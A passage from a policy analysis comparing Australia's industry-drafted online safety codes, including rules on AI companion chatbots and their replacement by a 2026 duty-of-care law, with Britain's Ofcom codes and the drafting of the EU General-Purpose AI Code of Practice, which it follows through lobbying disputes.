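| Issue | Draft of November 2022 | Redraft of March 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a request for a compliance report | Six months | Two months | Part of the five codes registered in June 2023 |
| Whom the codes protect | In seven of the eight drafts, people ordinarily resident in Australia | People located in Australia | Part of the five codes registered in June 2023 |
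| Detecting known child sexual abuse material in file storage | Not required | Still not required | eSafety refused the code and wrote its own rule |

Industry conceded a deadline and a definition but not the scanning of stored files, which would have cost more and was far more controversial. The associations objected that scanning threatened users' privacy. eSafety replied that services could compare a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known abuse images, a method that rarely produces false matches and that over 200 organisations already used in one form. This reply addresses the worry about wrongly accusing people better than the objection to companies searching private files at all. eSafety also noted that the draft fell short of voluntary principles that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Dropbox had endorsed. Lack of ability therefore seems unlikely to explain why the draft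 left out scanning, at least for those companies.

### The search engine code and generative AI

eSafety did delay the search engine code because of generative AI. Its announcement in June 2023 described the draft as no longer fit for purpose, given recently announced plans to build AI tools into search, and asked for a new version within four weeks. The associations took longer. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, they submitted the new code on 14 August, and the Commissioner approved it on 7 September. eSafety registered it on 12 September, about three months after the first five.

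The episode weakens one of the main arguments for letting industry write the rules. In its 2024 position paper, eSafety said one benefit of co-regulation is that companies can use their knowledge of future products to write codes that will last. Here, eSafety was reacting to public announcements, and the industry building the products had submitted a code that did not adequately cover them. Companies may know what is coming but have no reason to write it into a rule that will bind them. Still, the three-month delay was modest, and eSafety got the code it wanted without having to write it.

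### The second round and the chatbot rules

eSafety issued notices for the second round on 1 July 2024, this time to five associations. The software industry's association, BSA, had withdrawn from the drafting, although the codes would still bind its members. Companies had complained that eSafety's expectations in the first round were unclear, so the new position paper suggested specific measures for each section. The associations wanted at least 12 months to write the drafts. eSafety gave them until 19 December, a little under six.

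Public consultation ran from 22 October to 22 November 2024, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Consultation Opens on 'Phase Two' of Online Safety Codes* (2024). eSafety then extended the deadline twice at industry's request. The associations submitted seven drafts on 28 February 2025 and the app store draft on 27 March.

In April the Commissioner again told industry that the drafts were not good enough. eSafety said they relied largely on parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default, and that several important codes had no age checks, so services could not be sure of applying the protections to children. It also said the drafts did too little about AI chatbots that simulate sexualised interactions with children. eSafety had raised similar concerns about several drafts since October 2024. It gave industry until 20 May to submit final versions.

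There were nine codes by then, because social media had one for its main features and another for messaging. In June 2025 the Commissioner approved the three codes for search engines, hosting and internet providers. She asked for further changes to the others, including stronger protections on AI companions, which are chatbots meant to act as a friend or partner. School nurses had told eSafety that children as young as 10 were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, sometimes in sexualised conversations. eSafety acknowledged that these reports were anecdotal. The Commissioner said she would write her own rules if industry's changes did not satisfy her.

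eSafety registered the remaining six codes in September 2025. eSafety summarises the main duties on companion chatbots as follows. A service must either prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit and similar material or use appropriate age checks, and it must offer crisis and mental health information. The law firm Bird & Bird adds in *Digital Duty of Care* that a service with a companion feature must also carry out a separate risk assessment. For illegal material, the same chatbots fall under a rule that eSafety wrote itself in the first round, as a briefing on the company Character.AI in eSafety's *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026) explains.

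Negotiation was faster here. The chatbot rules were registered about five months after the Commissioner's warning in April, whereas eSafety took almost 13 months to write and register its two fallback rules. But industry acted under a credible threat, because eSafety had already carried out the same threat in the first round.

The age checks also changed. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* reports that the registered codes require app stores to have appropriate age checks before anyone can download an app rated 18+. This is a substantial change from the drafts, which eSafety had criticised for leaving protection mainly to parents, although that criticism covered the whole set rather than the app store draft alone.

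The last codes arrived 14 months after the notices. Industry's estimate of 12 months was closer than eSafety's estimate of six, though the associations controlled how quickly they worked and how soon they addressed objections they had first heard in October.

### Who took part

The largest companies had several ways to influence the codes. Their associations wrote the drafts, they could also comment individually, and eSafety encouraged them to talk to it directly. In the second round, the drafters also held roundtables with other groups, but outsiders' main chance to contribute was a short period for written comments.

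In the first round, much of the discussion took place before the public consultation in September 2022. The steering group had already given eSafety drafts in February, in May and June, and in August. Reset.Tech Australia's *Does digital co-regulation function in children's best interests?* (2024) argues that consumers need to take part in drafting before the consultation, because written comments come after the drafters have settled the main ideas. The first-round dates support this point about timing. However, Reset.Tech is an advocacy group, and its paper summarises a roundtable of 13 academics and civil society experts, so it represents critics of the scheme rather than a cross-section of opinion.

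The public also could not see the drafts that the associations submitted in November 2022 until the associations published them on 22 February 2023, after eSafety had found them inadequate. According to InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns*, publication followed complaints about secrecy, including from the Greens senator David Shoebridge. Australian public interest groups had neither the information nor the place in the negotiations that Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would have given them.

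Taking part is also a heavy burden for small organisations. Digital Rights Watch's *DRW Submission Draft Phase 2 online safety codes* (2024), a response to the second-round drafts, lists at least ten earlier submissions the group had made on online safety since February 2020, including separate ones on the first-round codes and on the rules that replaced two of them. A group following the scheme closely had to argue its case to industry, and then again to eSafety when industry's draft failed. Reset.Tech's participants described the first round as exhausting for public interest representatives and thought that children's advocates lacked the resources to balance industry. Wagner found the same burden in American rule-making, although in Australia it came more from the number of consultations than from the volume of paper in any one of them.

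None of the associations appeared to have a pornography provider as a direct member, although pornography was a central subject of the second round. eSafety told the associations to consult these companies and said it would consider their efforts to do so when deciding whether to register the codes.

### Whether eSafety could amend a draft

Legally, eSafety could only accept or refuse a code. In an August 2025 letter, published in eSafety's *LOG 129 Document Set* (2025), the Commissioner stated that she had no power to write or change a code's content.

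In practice eSafety had more influence than that suggests. It commented on early drafts, set out its objections before making a final decision, and sometimes named the wording or number it would accept. For example, industry adopted its suggestion of two months for compliance reports. Having a separate code for each section also helped, because eSafety could refuse two in the first round without losing the other six.

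eSafety cannot keep the strong clauses of a code and delete the weak ones. Reset.Tech's paper recommends giving regulators that power, and cites a 2024 bill on misinformation that would have let Australia's media regulator reject individual provisions of a code. Without that power, eSafety has to decide whether a weak clause is serious enough to justify refusing the whole code, which could delay protections by a year or more.

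The arrangement also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In July 2025 the opposition's communications spokesperson, Melissa McIntosh, asked in a press release whether the Commissioner had gone too far, and criticism of the search engine code's age checks reached the Senate. The Commissioner replied that these were "industry's own codes" and referred further questions to DIGI. This was legally correct, but eSafety had told industry to write the code, chosen its subjects and rejected an earlier version, which industry then revised. A voter who disliked the result could reasonably have blamed either industry or eSafety.

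### Why the weakest company can set the level

An association has to find terms that its members will accept. According to Reset.Tech's paper, this tends to lower standards towards what the least able member can meet, because companies will not sign up to a code that some of them cannot follow. Australian codes bind whole sections of the industry, including small firms, so drafters have a defensible reason to keep the requirements low.

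The paper's clearest example is the first-round social media code, which makes accounts private by default for children under 16. Codes written by privacy regulators in Britain and Ireland set the age at 18. The comparison isn't exact, because those codes concern children's data and the Australian one concerns illegal material. The example also doesn't fit well with the explanation that an association's rules are limited by what its weakest member can do, because many of the companies represented in the drafting already gave older teenagers stronger protection abroad. Reset.Tech concludes that they chose a lower level for Australia. An association can therefore also produce a weak rule because its strongest members don't want to do more.

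Codes can reduce the first problem by requiring more of some companies than of others, which the Australian codes do by sorting many services into risk tiers. For example, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) has separate sets of measures for different kinds of service. Free tools and shared databases also help smaller firms, and eSafety listed several in a February 2023 letter arguing that file storage services could detect terrorist material.

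The second-round codes seem to have started from what large companies already did. The Commissioner wrote that the search engine code's measures for people who are not logged in, such as blurring explicit images, "merely codify" long-standing practice at major providers like Google. She made a similar point about the last six codes, but added that they raised the bar for the industry as a whole. If this is right, such codes are more useful for bringing other companies up to the large companies' level than for making the large companies do more.

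### Industry's defence

The case for letting industry draft the codes is that companies know how their services work, so they can write measures that engineers can implement. A company that helped write a rule may also be more willing to follow it. The associations defended the search engine code as a balance between protecting children and letting adults search privately. When eSafety registered the last six codes, *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* presented them as proof of what industry and government could achieve together. The Commissioner also called the result a success for co-regulation, and said the public could be confident that the codes contained measures that industry itself considered feasible.

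The argument from knowledge is sound, but it doesn't require industry to draft the codes. When eSafety wrote the two fallback rules, companies explained the technical difficulties in their comments, and eSafety added exceptions. The argument from acceptance is harder to judge. The associations' public support made a dispute over the second-round codes less likely, but a press release welcoming the codes is weak evidence that companies will comply. The associations also had good reason to prefer their own codes to rules that eSafety would otherwise have imposed.

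### The British alternative

In Britain, Ofcom drafts the codes itself. It publishes a draft, takes comments from companies and everyone else, and decides on the final version, which then goes to Parliament. Companies still have plenty of opportunity to influence the text, but Ofcom can rewrite a clause it finds too weak and keep the rest.

It also took less time. The table shows the number of complete months from the formal start (eSafety's notices in Australia and the opening of Ofcom's consultation in Britain) until the rules took effect.

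| Rules | Formal start | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, first five codes | April 2022 | December 2023 | 20 |
| Australia, first search engine code | April 2022 | March 2024 | 23 |
| Australia, eSafety's two fallback rules | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| Australia, last six codes of the second round | July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 |
| Britain, illegal content codes | November 2023 | March 2025 | 16 |
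| Britain, children's codes | May 2024 | July 2025 | 14 |

These figures make Ofcom look somewhat faster than it was, because it had drafts ready when its consultations opened and had started gathering evidence in 2022, before the Act passed. But eSafety and the associations had also done some work before the notices, including several months of talks ahead of each round. The figures don't support the idea that industry drafting is faster.

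The slowest Australian rules were those that eSafety had to write again after industry had drafted them. eSafety refused two of industry's drafts almost 14 months after the notices of April 2022, then took nearly 13 months to register its own rules. If the law had let it start in April 2022, at the same pace it would have finished in early May 2023, before it registered any of industry's codes. But it might have needed longer without industry's drafts to build on.

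## What the Australian codes achieved and why they are being replaced

By March 2026, industry codes or eSafety's own rules applied to all eight sections of the online industry. In November Parliament passed a law that replaces them. The evidence partly supports the explanation that industry wrote itself soft rules and the government eventually noticed, but the codes also had faults that had little to do with who wrote them.

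### Comparing the codes with rules written by regulators

Reset.Tech Australia, an advocacy group, argues that industry drafting made the codes weaker than rules regulators wrote elsewhere. Accounts are private by default up to age 16 in Australia, compared with 18 in Britain and Ireland. The group says this difference matters because private accounts keep strangers away from children. It cites leaked Facebook research suggesting that the site's friend recommendations were behind 75% of grooming cases, and says making an account private switches those recommendations off.

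The group's other example is location data. It says Britain and Ireland ban services from collecting a child's live location, while the Australian codes only stop services from broadcasting it. A company that collects the data can still publish it by accident or lose it to hackers.

Parts of this comparison are weak. To show the scale of the problem, the group cites an estimate that online advertising auctions broadcast an Australian's data 449 times a day on average, but that figure isn't specific to children or to their locations. Reset.Tech Australia's *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people*, an earlier report on the draft codes, describes the foreign rules more narrowly, as preventing the unnecessary collection of children's location data. It also gives a third example, the reporting of child sexual abuse, but says requirements "could be higher" in industry's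 draft than in British legislation, which, read literally, favours industry.

To isolate the effect of industry drafting, we would need to compare rules on the same subject, under the same law, that differ only in who wrote them. The British and Irish privacy codes don't allow that comparison. eSafety also approved the Australian code, so any weakness in it is partly eSafety's responsibility.

Two comparisons within Australia come closer. The first uses the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the government issued under the same Act but eSafety cannot directly enforce. Reset.Tech points out that they call for strong default privacy settings for everyone under 18, so the industry code falls short of what the government wanted. The group's clearest quotation comes from a 2024 amendment, made after eSafety registered the code in June 2023, but it says the expectations already showed an intention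 to protect all children up to 18.

The second comparison is between industry's refused drafts and the rules that eSafety wrote to replace them. One of the drafts left out scanning stored files for known child abuse images. The drafts and the replacement rules cover the same subject, under the same law and in the same period. But eSafety wrote its own rules only for the two sections where industry's drafts were worst, so this comparison probably exaggerates the usual difference between industry's rules and eSafety's.

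The evidence suggests that industry drafting weakened some protections, but it can't show by how much across the codes as a whole. Reset.Tech argues that companies chose the lower standards, since many already did more overseas. This is the kind of evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it is indirect. A company may do more abroad because the law there requires it, and see no reason to volunteer the same at home.

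### Legal advice and public opinion

Reset.Tech also published legal advice that the co-regulatory process for the first-round codes had led to lower standards of default privacy than the Online Safety Act was meant to provide. If so, the Commissioner should arguably have refused to register the social media code. Parents and charities had no easy way to test this argument because they had no right to tribunal review.

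The group had also commissioned evidence on what the public thought. In December 2022 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,508 Australian adults:

- 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.
- 73% favoured having the eSafety Commissioner draft online safety codes.
- 76% preferred the Information Commissioner, who regulates privacy, to draft any privacy code for children.

Teenagers were even less trusting. The earlier report cites a separate result in which 14% of them trusted social media companies to write the rules.

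These figures are a problem for co-regulation, which depends on the public accepting industry-written rules. However, YouGov asked its questions about a month after the associations submitted their first drafts and six months before eSafety registered any code, so the answers reflect people's view of the industry rather than their experience of the codes. Someone who doesn't trust companies to write rules alone might still accept a company draft that a regulator can reject.

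### From registration to enforcement

Strict wording achieves little if companies ignore it. When the last second-round codes took effect in March 2026, eSafety said it would monitor compliance, use its investigation powers and take enforcement action "where there is systemic non-compliance". Concentrating on systemic failures makes sense for a small regulator and fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to save tougher measures for companies that persuasion has not moved. But eSafety has to decide how many failures count as systemic, and a company may expect it to overlook the first few.

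In an earlier case, in September 2025, eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services people had used to make sexual images of children. Two months later eSafety announced that the company had withdrawn the services from Australia. eSafety achieved this without a fine, but the company left the market without making its product safe. Websites of this kind also fall under one of the two rules that eSafety wrote itself, so the case is better evidence of what a regulator can enforce than of how well industry drafts codes.

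For AI companions, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of how the same chatbots treated apparent children before and after March 2026. Companies' compliance reports cannot fully replace such tests, because in them companies describe their own conduct. The law that replaces the codes should make testing easier. The Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft from September 2026, would allow eSafety to use accounts under false identities, known as sock puppets, and to generate material with AI through them where possessing or producing it is not a crime. This power would override any agreement to the contrary, including a company's terms of use.

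Parliament passed the new law less than nine months after the last of the second-round codes took effect, without waiting to see how the codes performed. The review that recommended the change had finished before industry submitted any second-round drafts to eSafety for approval.

### The Rickard review

Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, led the independent review of the Online Safety Act. She completed it in October 2024, and the government released it in February 2025. The review covered the whole Act, including eSafety's powers to have material taken down, the unenforceable expectations and the codes.

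According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, the review found that the existing system had "delivered important protections" but could no longer cope with the scale and complexity of online harms. Britain and the European Union had already made companies responsible for managing the risks their services create. The review concluded that only this approach would bring lasting improvement, and recommended a duty of care, a general legal obligation on companies to prevent foreseeable harm.

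A general duty leaves companies unsure what they must do, so detailed codes can still be useful. Under Recommendation 9 of the review, the regulator would make the codes, and following one would not give a company a safe harbour, which is protection from being found in breach of the law.

The second part of the recommendation matters as much as the first. Suppose a code requires private accounts up to age 16, and a platform makes the accounts of 17-year-olds public. A safe harbour would mean the platform had met its general duty, even if it knew that strangers were using those accounts to find victims. Without one, the regulator could still argue that the duty required more.

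Removing the safe harbour therefore means companies have less to gain from weakening a code. It also gives them less certainty, because a company can follow every line of the code and still face a fine. Smaller firms may find that harder to plan for than large ones with big legal departments.

British law, by contrast, treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having met the duties those codes cover. This may be part of its appeal to companies. The Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care stakeholder consultation May* (2026), which summarises more than 40 meetings on the planned duty, reports that industry often preferred the British framework because it was said to offer more certainty.

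### From the review to the new law

The government published its response to the review on 14 April 2026 (Department of Infrastructure, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, 2026), about 14 months after releasing the review. eSafety and the associations spent part of this time finishing codes that the government had already been advised to replace.

The government moved quickly from consultation meetings in May and June to a draft law dated 8 September. Comments closed on 22 September, which gave outsiders about two weeks to respond to more than 70 pages. This was less time than the associations had to allow for comments on their codes, which was at least 30 days.

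At the meetings, companies broadly supported a duty of care but asked the government to phase the codes out gradually, allow at least 12 months for the transition, and treat compliance with a code as compliance with the duty in the meantime. The last request would have given them a temporary safe harbour based on rules that industry had mostly drafted. They may have made it because they found the codes comfortable, or because they had spent a lot of money on complying and did not want to start again. The law firm Mallesons expected some companies to resent the change for the second reason.

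The September draft gave companies the 12 months, but its transitional provisions did not include the temporary safe harbour. A separate schedule would remove the whole division of the Online Safety Act on industry codes and standards, and was to take effect at the same time as the new duty.

Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported that it resulted from a deal between the government and the Greens. The repeal appears to have survived the negotiations, since *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (The Express Tribune, 2026) says the duty takes effect in a year and replaces the codes. *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* (Telecompaper) shows that the first of eSafety's new powers, including some against nudify apps, were already in force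 by 4 December.

If the final Act kept the draft's timetable, the codes will end in late November or early December 2027. The last six second-round codes will then have been in force for about 21 months, roughly as long as they took to produce.

The new law also exposes large companies to larger fines. The maximum is A$109 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies to companies with global turnover above about A$2.2 billion.

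### Why the government gave up on codes

One explanation is that industry had too much influence over the codes. Reset.Tech noted in 2024 that bills then before Parliament on children's privacy and on scams would have regulators or government departments draft the codes. This suggests that the government still wanted codes but had lost confidence in industry to write them. Official guidance had also long advised direct regulation for serious risks, such as child sexual abuse, and co-regulation for minor ones. A 2020 report by a government department, which Reset.Tech quotes through Lee and Wilding, had already warned that industry drafting suited technical questions better than consumer protection.

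The other explanation is that the codes were slow and covered the wrong things. They dealt with particular classes of material, such as terrorist videos or pornography, but an endless feed can harm a child without showing any such material. They also divided the industry into eight sections, although a single app may now combine messaging, search and a chatbot. The official reasons mostly fit this explanation. According to the consultation summary, companies and campaigners generally agreed that a duty of care would move regulation from reacting to harmful content towards preventing harm through service design.

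The repeal covers the fallback rules that eSafety wrote as well as the codes that industry wrote. If the government had objected only to industry's authorship, it could have kept eSafety's rules and asked eSafety to replace the industry codes. Of the two explanations, the second therefore better accounts for the repeal of the whole system.

Industry's influence better explains why the government did not ask the associations to write new codes on how to meet the duty, which eSafety could have approved as before. The review recommended against this, and the September draft relied instead on the duty itself, guidelines from eSafety and binding requirements for risk assessments.

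The two explanations also overlap. The codes were slow partly because industry submitted drafts that eSafety refused. But Parliament had decided that the codes should be about classes of material, and the associations could not have changed that by drafting better.

None of this shows strong capture. The review found that the existing system provided important protections, and eSafety twice rejected industry's terms. Weak capture is better supported, at least for the social media code's default privacy settings, but even there the evidence of intent is incomplete.

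### Who makes the rules now

The September draft divided the work of the codes between the communications minister, eSafety and the companies themselves.

| Decision | Who makes it under the September draft |
|---|---|
| Adding new types of harmful material or conduct | Minister, after considering eSafety's advice |
| Adding design features that count as harmful | Minister, after considering eSafety's advice |
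| Exempting services from the duty | Minister, after considering eSafety's advice |
| Choosing controls that services must offer their users | Minister |
| Setting detailed requirements for risk assessments | eSafety |
| Setting requirements for handling complaints | eSafety |
| Choosing safety measures for a particular service | The company, with any guidelines that eSafety publishes |

Under the draft, companies no longer write rules for their whole industry, but each still has a good deal of influence over what it must do. A company assesses the risks of its own service at least once a year and records what it will do about them. It must provide a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", taking into account the likelihood and severity of the harm, what it knows or ought to know, the available remedies and whether their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

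This should make it less likely that the weakest member sets the standard. A large company can't defend a poor safeguard by saying that a small rival couldn't afford a better one, because the test is based on the large company's own risks and options. But eSafety now has to judge many separate assessments instead of a few codes, and the company being assessed usually knows most about what a safeguard would cost. Industry therefore keeps part of the information advantage it had when it drafted the codes.

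eSafety would have better ways to check what it is told. It could demand a risk assessment within 30 days, compared with the two months that the first-round codes allowed for a compliance report. Sock puppet accounts would let it see for itself how a service treats a child. DIGI told Reuters that this power raises serious privacy issues. It also called the law too vague for businesses to know how to comply. Vagueness is a real cost of replacing detailed codes with a general duty, and some industry groups fear that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe.

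The new system also contains parts of the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Under the draft, university researchers approved by eSafety could obtain company data and use their own sock puppets. Legal academics quoted by So said that the law would also make it easier for people harmed by a platform to seek compensation, so enforcement would not depend entirely on eSafety. Outside groups still have no guaranteed place in talks between eSafety and a company.

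The minister's role creates a different risk. Unlike an independent regulator, a minister has to think about elections, party colleagues and the next news story, which can make unpopular decisions harder. Large platforms can lobby a minister as well as a regulator. A government may also want to restrict material because it is politically awkward. That could move the rules as far from the public interest as regulatory capture would, even though industry would not have caused it.

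The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued that the September draft left the minister with too much power over what Australians could see online. Limits on new rule-making powers had broad support in the earlier consultation, and companies worried that they could not predict what the duty would later cover.

Under the draft, the minister had to consider eSafety's advice before adding a new type of harm, and Parliament could strike down the decision. But Mallesons noted that companies could challenge such a decision in court only for legal error, and could not ask a tribunal to review its merits. Under the codes, an association could ask for a merits review when eSafety refused its draft code.

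The September draft of the bill would have let the minister, Anika Wells, use some powers without first asking eSafety for advice, including her power over the controls that services must offer users. In October she reduced her own powers in a revised bill, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). The power over user controls was still under discussion in November, when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) dealt with it under a separate heading.

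## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Australia abandoned its industry codes in November 2026, three months after the European Union gained the power to enforce an AI law that relies on a code. The European Commission published that code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025. It deals directly with frontier risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent experts wrote the drafts and companies commented on them, whereas in Australia industry associations wrote the drafts and the regulator accepted or refused them. Each company then decided whether to sign the EU code.

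### What the Act requires and what signing brings

The AI Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and offer them in Europe. Every provider must document its models, inform businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must:

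- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a company must run, how much risk is acceptable or how strong its security must be. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that supply these details. The AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". Companies later relied on that difference in wording.

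Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Under the Act, the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

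The code falls short of a safe harbour. Its list of objectives states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach. The EU scheme therefore lies between the British one, where following Ofcom's codes counts as meeting the duty, and the Rickard review's proposal for Australia, where following a code would not.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Paul Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society write that a non-signatory has to show that its own methods work as well as those in the code, which takes a lot of effort.

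Under the Act, the Commission could impose common rules of its own if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission would have to propose its own rules if the big companies stayed out, but Article 56 makes this power optional and ties it to a missing or inadequate code. A company could therefore refuse to sign an adequate code without triggering the power. As adopted in 2024, the Act also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

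### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office invited people to take part at the end of July 2024 and held the opening meeting in September. About 1,000 participants joined four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with systemic risk, covering risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs of the safety groups said they had backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking.

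The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which they missed by about ten weeks. Companies were pressing the Commission to postpone the Act's rules altogether, but it refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate shortly before the duties took effect on 2 August.

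Drafting took about nine months from the opening meeting, while Australia's second round took 14 months from eSafety's notices to the last codes. The chairs could also rewrite weak clauses between drafts, which removes the main advantage industry gets from writing the first draft. Companies could still influence the code in other ways.

### Which commitments changed

The chairs wrote in the third draft that they had "refined" the commitments after reviewing comments on the second draft, while keeping the code's objectives. Some of these changes were substantial, as were some made in the final version.

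| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A mandatory risk in the second draft, optional in the third | Not on the mandatory list, but providers must look for risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside checks before release | Third draft: outside assessment of systemic risks, including tests of the model | Outside tests of the model |
| Protection against theft of the model | Third draft: at least a named security level defined by the research organisation RAND | A goal that the company sets, covering at least insiders and attackers who don't work for a state |
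| Output that infringes copyright | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of use |

The fiercest argument was over discrimination. The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from additional risks, which were optional. The mandatory list still included large-scale illegal discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, found that Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, to make assessing discrimination optional. The third draft made that change, so providers had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

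In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the Act objected in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president. They wrote that making assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement. The final text partly met their objection. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a set process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a provider may conclude from that process that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk.

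The matching papers are better evidence than timing alone that lobbying caused the change in the third draft, because they show two companies asking for the exact result they got. There was also a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. The chairs may have found that argument convincing regardless of who made it. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the investigation shows action and intent by industry, but not that the action changed the text or that the public interest required the earlier version.

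Outside testing matters more for frontier oversight. The final code requires independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or the company searched early and found no one qualified. The second exception could become a loophole because the field has few evaluators. Still, the requirement's survival is significant, since Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a participant from a non-profit organisation who saw the industry resist outside evaluation. Its scope did become narrower, because testing a model is only one part of assessing its risks. Evaluators could find that a model helps with a cyberattack without examining whether the company's plan for limiting access is any good.

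The final text is more flexible on security than earlier drafts, but less precise. A supervisor can check a company's defences more easily against a named level than against a goal the company sets for itself. However, a fixed level may be wrong for a model that is much more or less dangerous than the drafters expected.

The same participant said the resistance on safety was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright. Even so, the final text replaced the third draft's "reasonable efforts" to prevent infringing output with a firmer duty. By contrast, the second draft required due diligence on datasets acquired from others, the third asked for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about them, and the final text dropped the measure. The final text was weaker than the first draft on several points, but the drafts did not move steadily towards what companies wanted.

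The final code also leaves each signatory to write its own safety framework and set its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. This part of the code resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. Companies write the documents that determine when a model is safe enough to release, even though industry did not write the code itself.

### The dispute over access

Campaigners and companies each complained that the process favoured the other. Corporate Europe Observatory, working with the German group LobbyControl, interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers. The AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies on the reported list, nearly half, were from the US. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, never received the promised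 minutes.

Those organisations attended large online meetings instead. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During the meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. One participant recalled officials telling them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

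In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious allegation that leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If so, these companies could object to wording that nobody else had seen, when the chairs had least time to hear a reply. The article is an opinion piece and gives no documents or sources for this claim, so it carries less weight than the account of the workshops.

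Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants in the drafting heavily outweighed model developers. Two lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, a firm known for advising technology companies, had made the same case just after the first draft in a commentary for IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. They calculated that providers made up about 4% of participants and noted that the chairs came mostly from universities. They also cited Article 56, under which providers may be invited to help draw up the code while others have only a supporting role. They argued that providers know how the technology works and would have to follow the code.

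Both descriptions can be true. Four per cent of 1,000 is about 40 participants, close to the number of companies implied by the list of provider workshops. But participants did not vote on the text, so their numbers are a poor measure of influence. Influence came from explaining problems to a chair and answering questions about them, and providers had far more chances to do so. A civil society group often had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

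The lawyers' argument from expertise justifies some separate meetings, because a company may not be willing to explain its security measures in front of its rivals and hundreds of strangers. But it doesn't justify withholding the minutes, since the organisers could have removed confidential details and let others respond to the rest. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would have required more, including a seat for a public interest group at the meetings.

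The two sides shared one concern, the role of outside consultants. The AI Office had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies to support the process. The lawyers warned in 2024 that such firms should not screen participants' comments. Corporate Europe Observatory later reported that the consultants did review or summarise written comments, and that all three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for example, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and the Centre's paying members included the largest technology companies. An expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict. The campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

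The US government also put pressure on the Commission, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, when its mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code. This makes it harder to attribute any weakening of the code to the industry. The Commission may instead have been worried about tariffs, or may have wanted lighter rules for its own economic reasons.

### Whether the code adopts the industry's outlook

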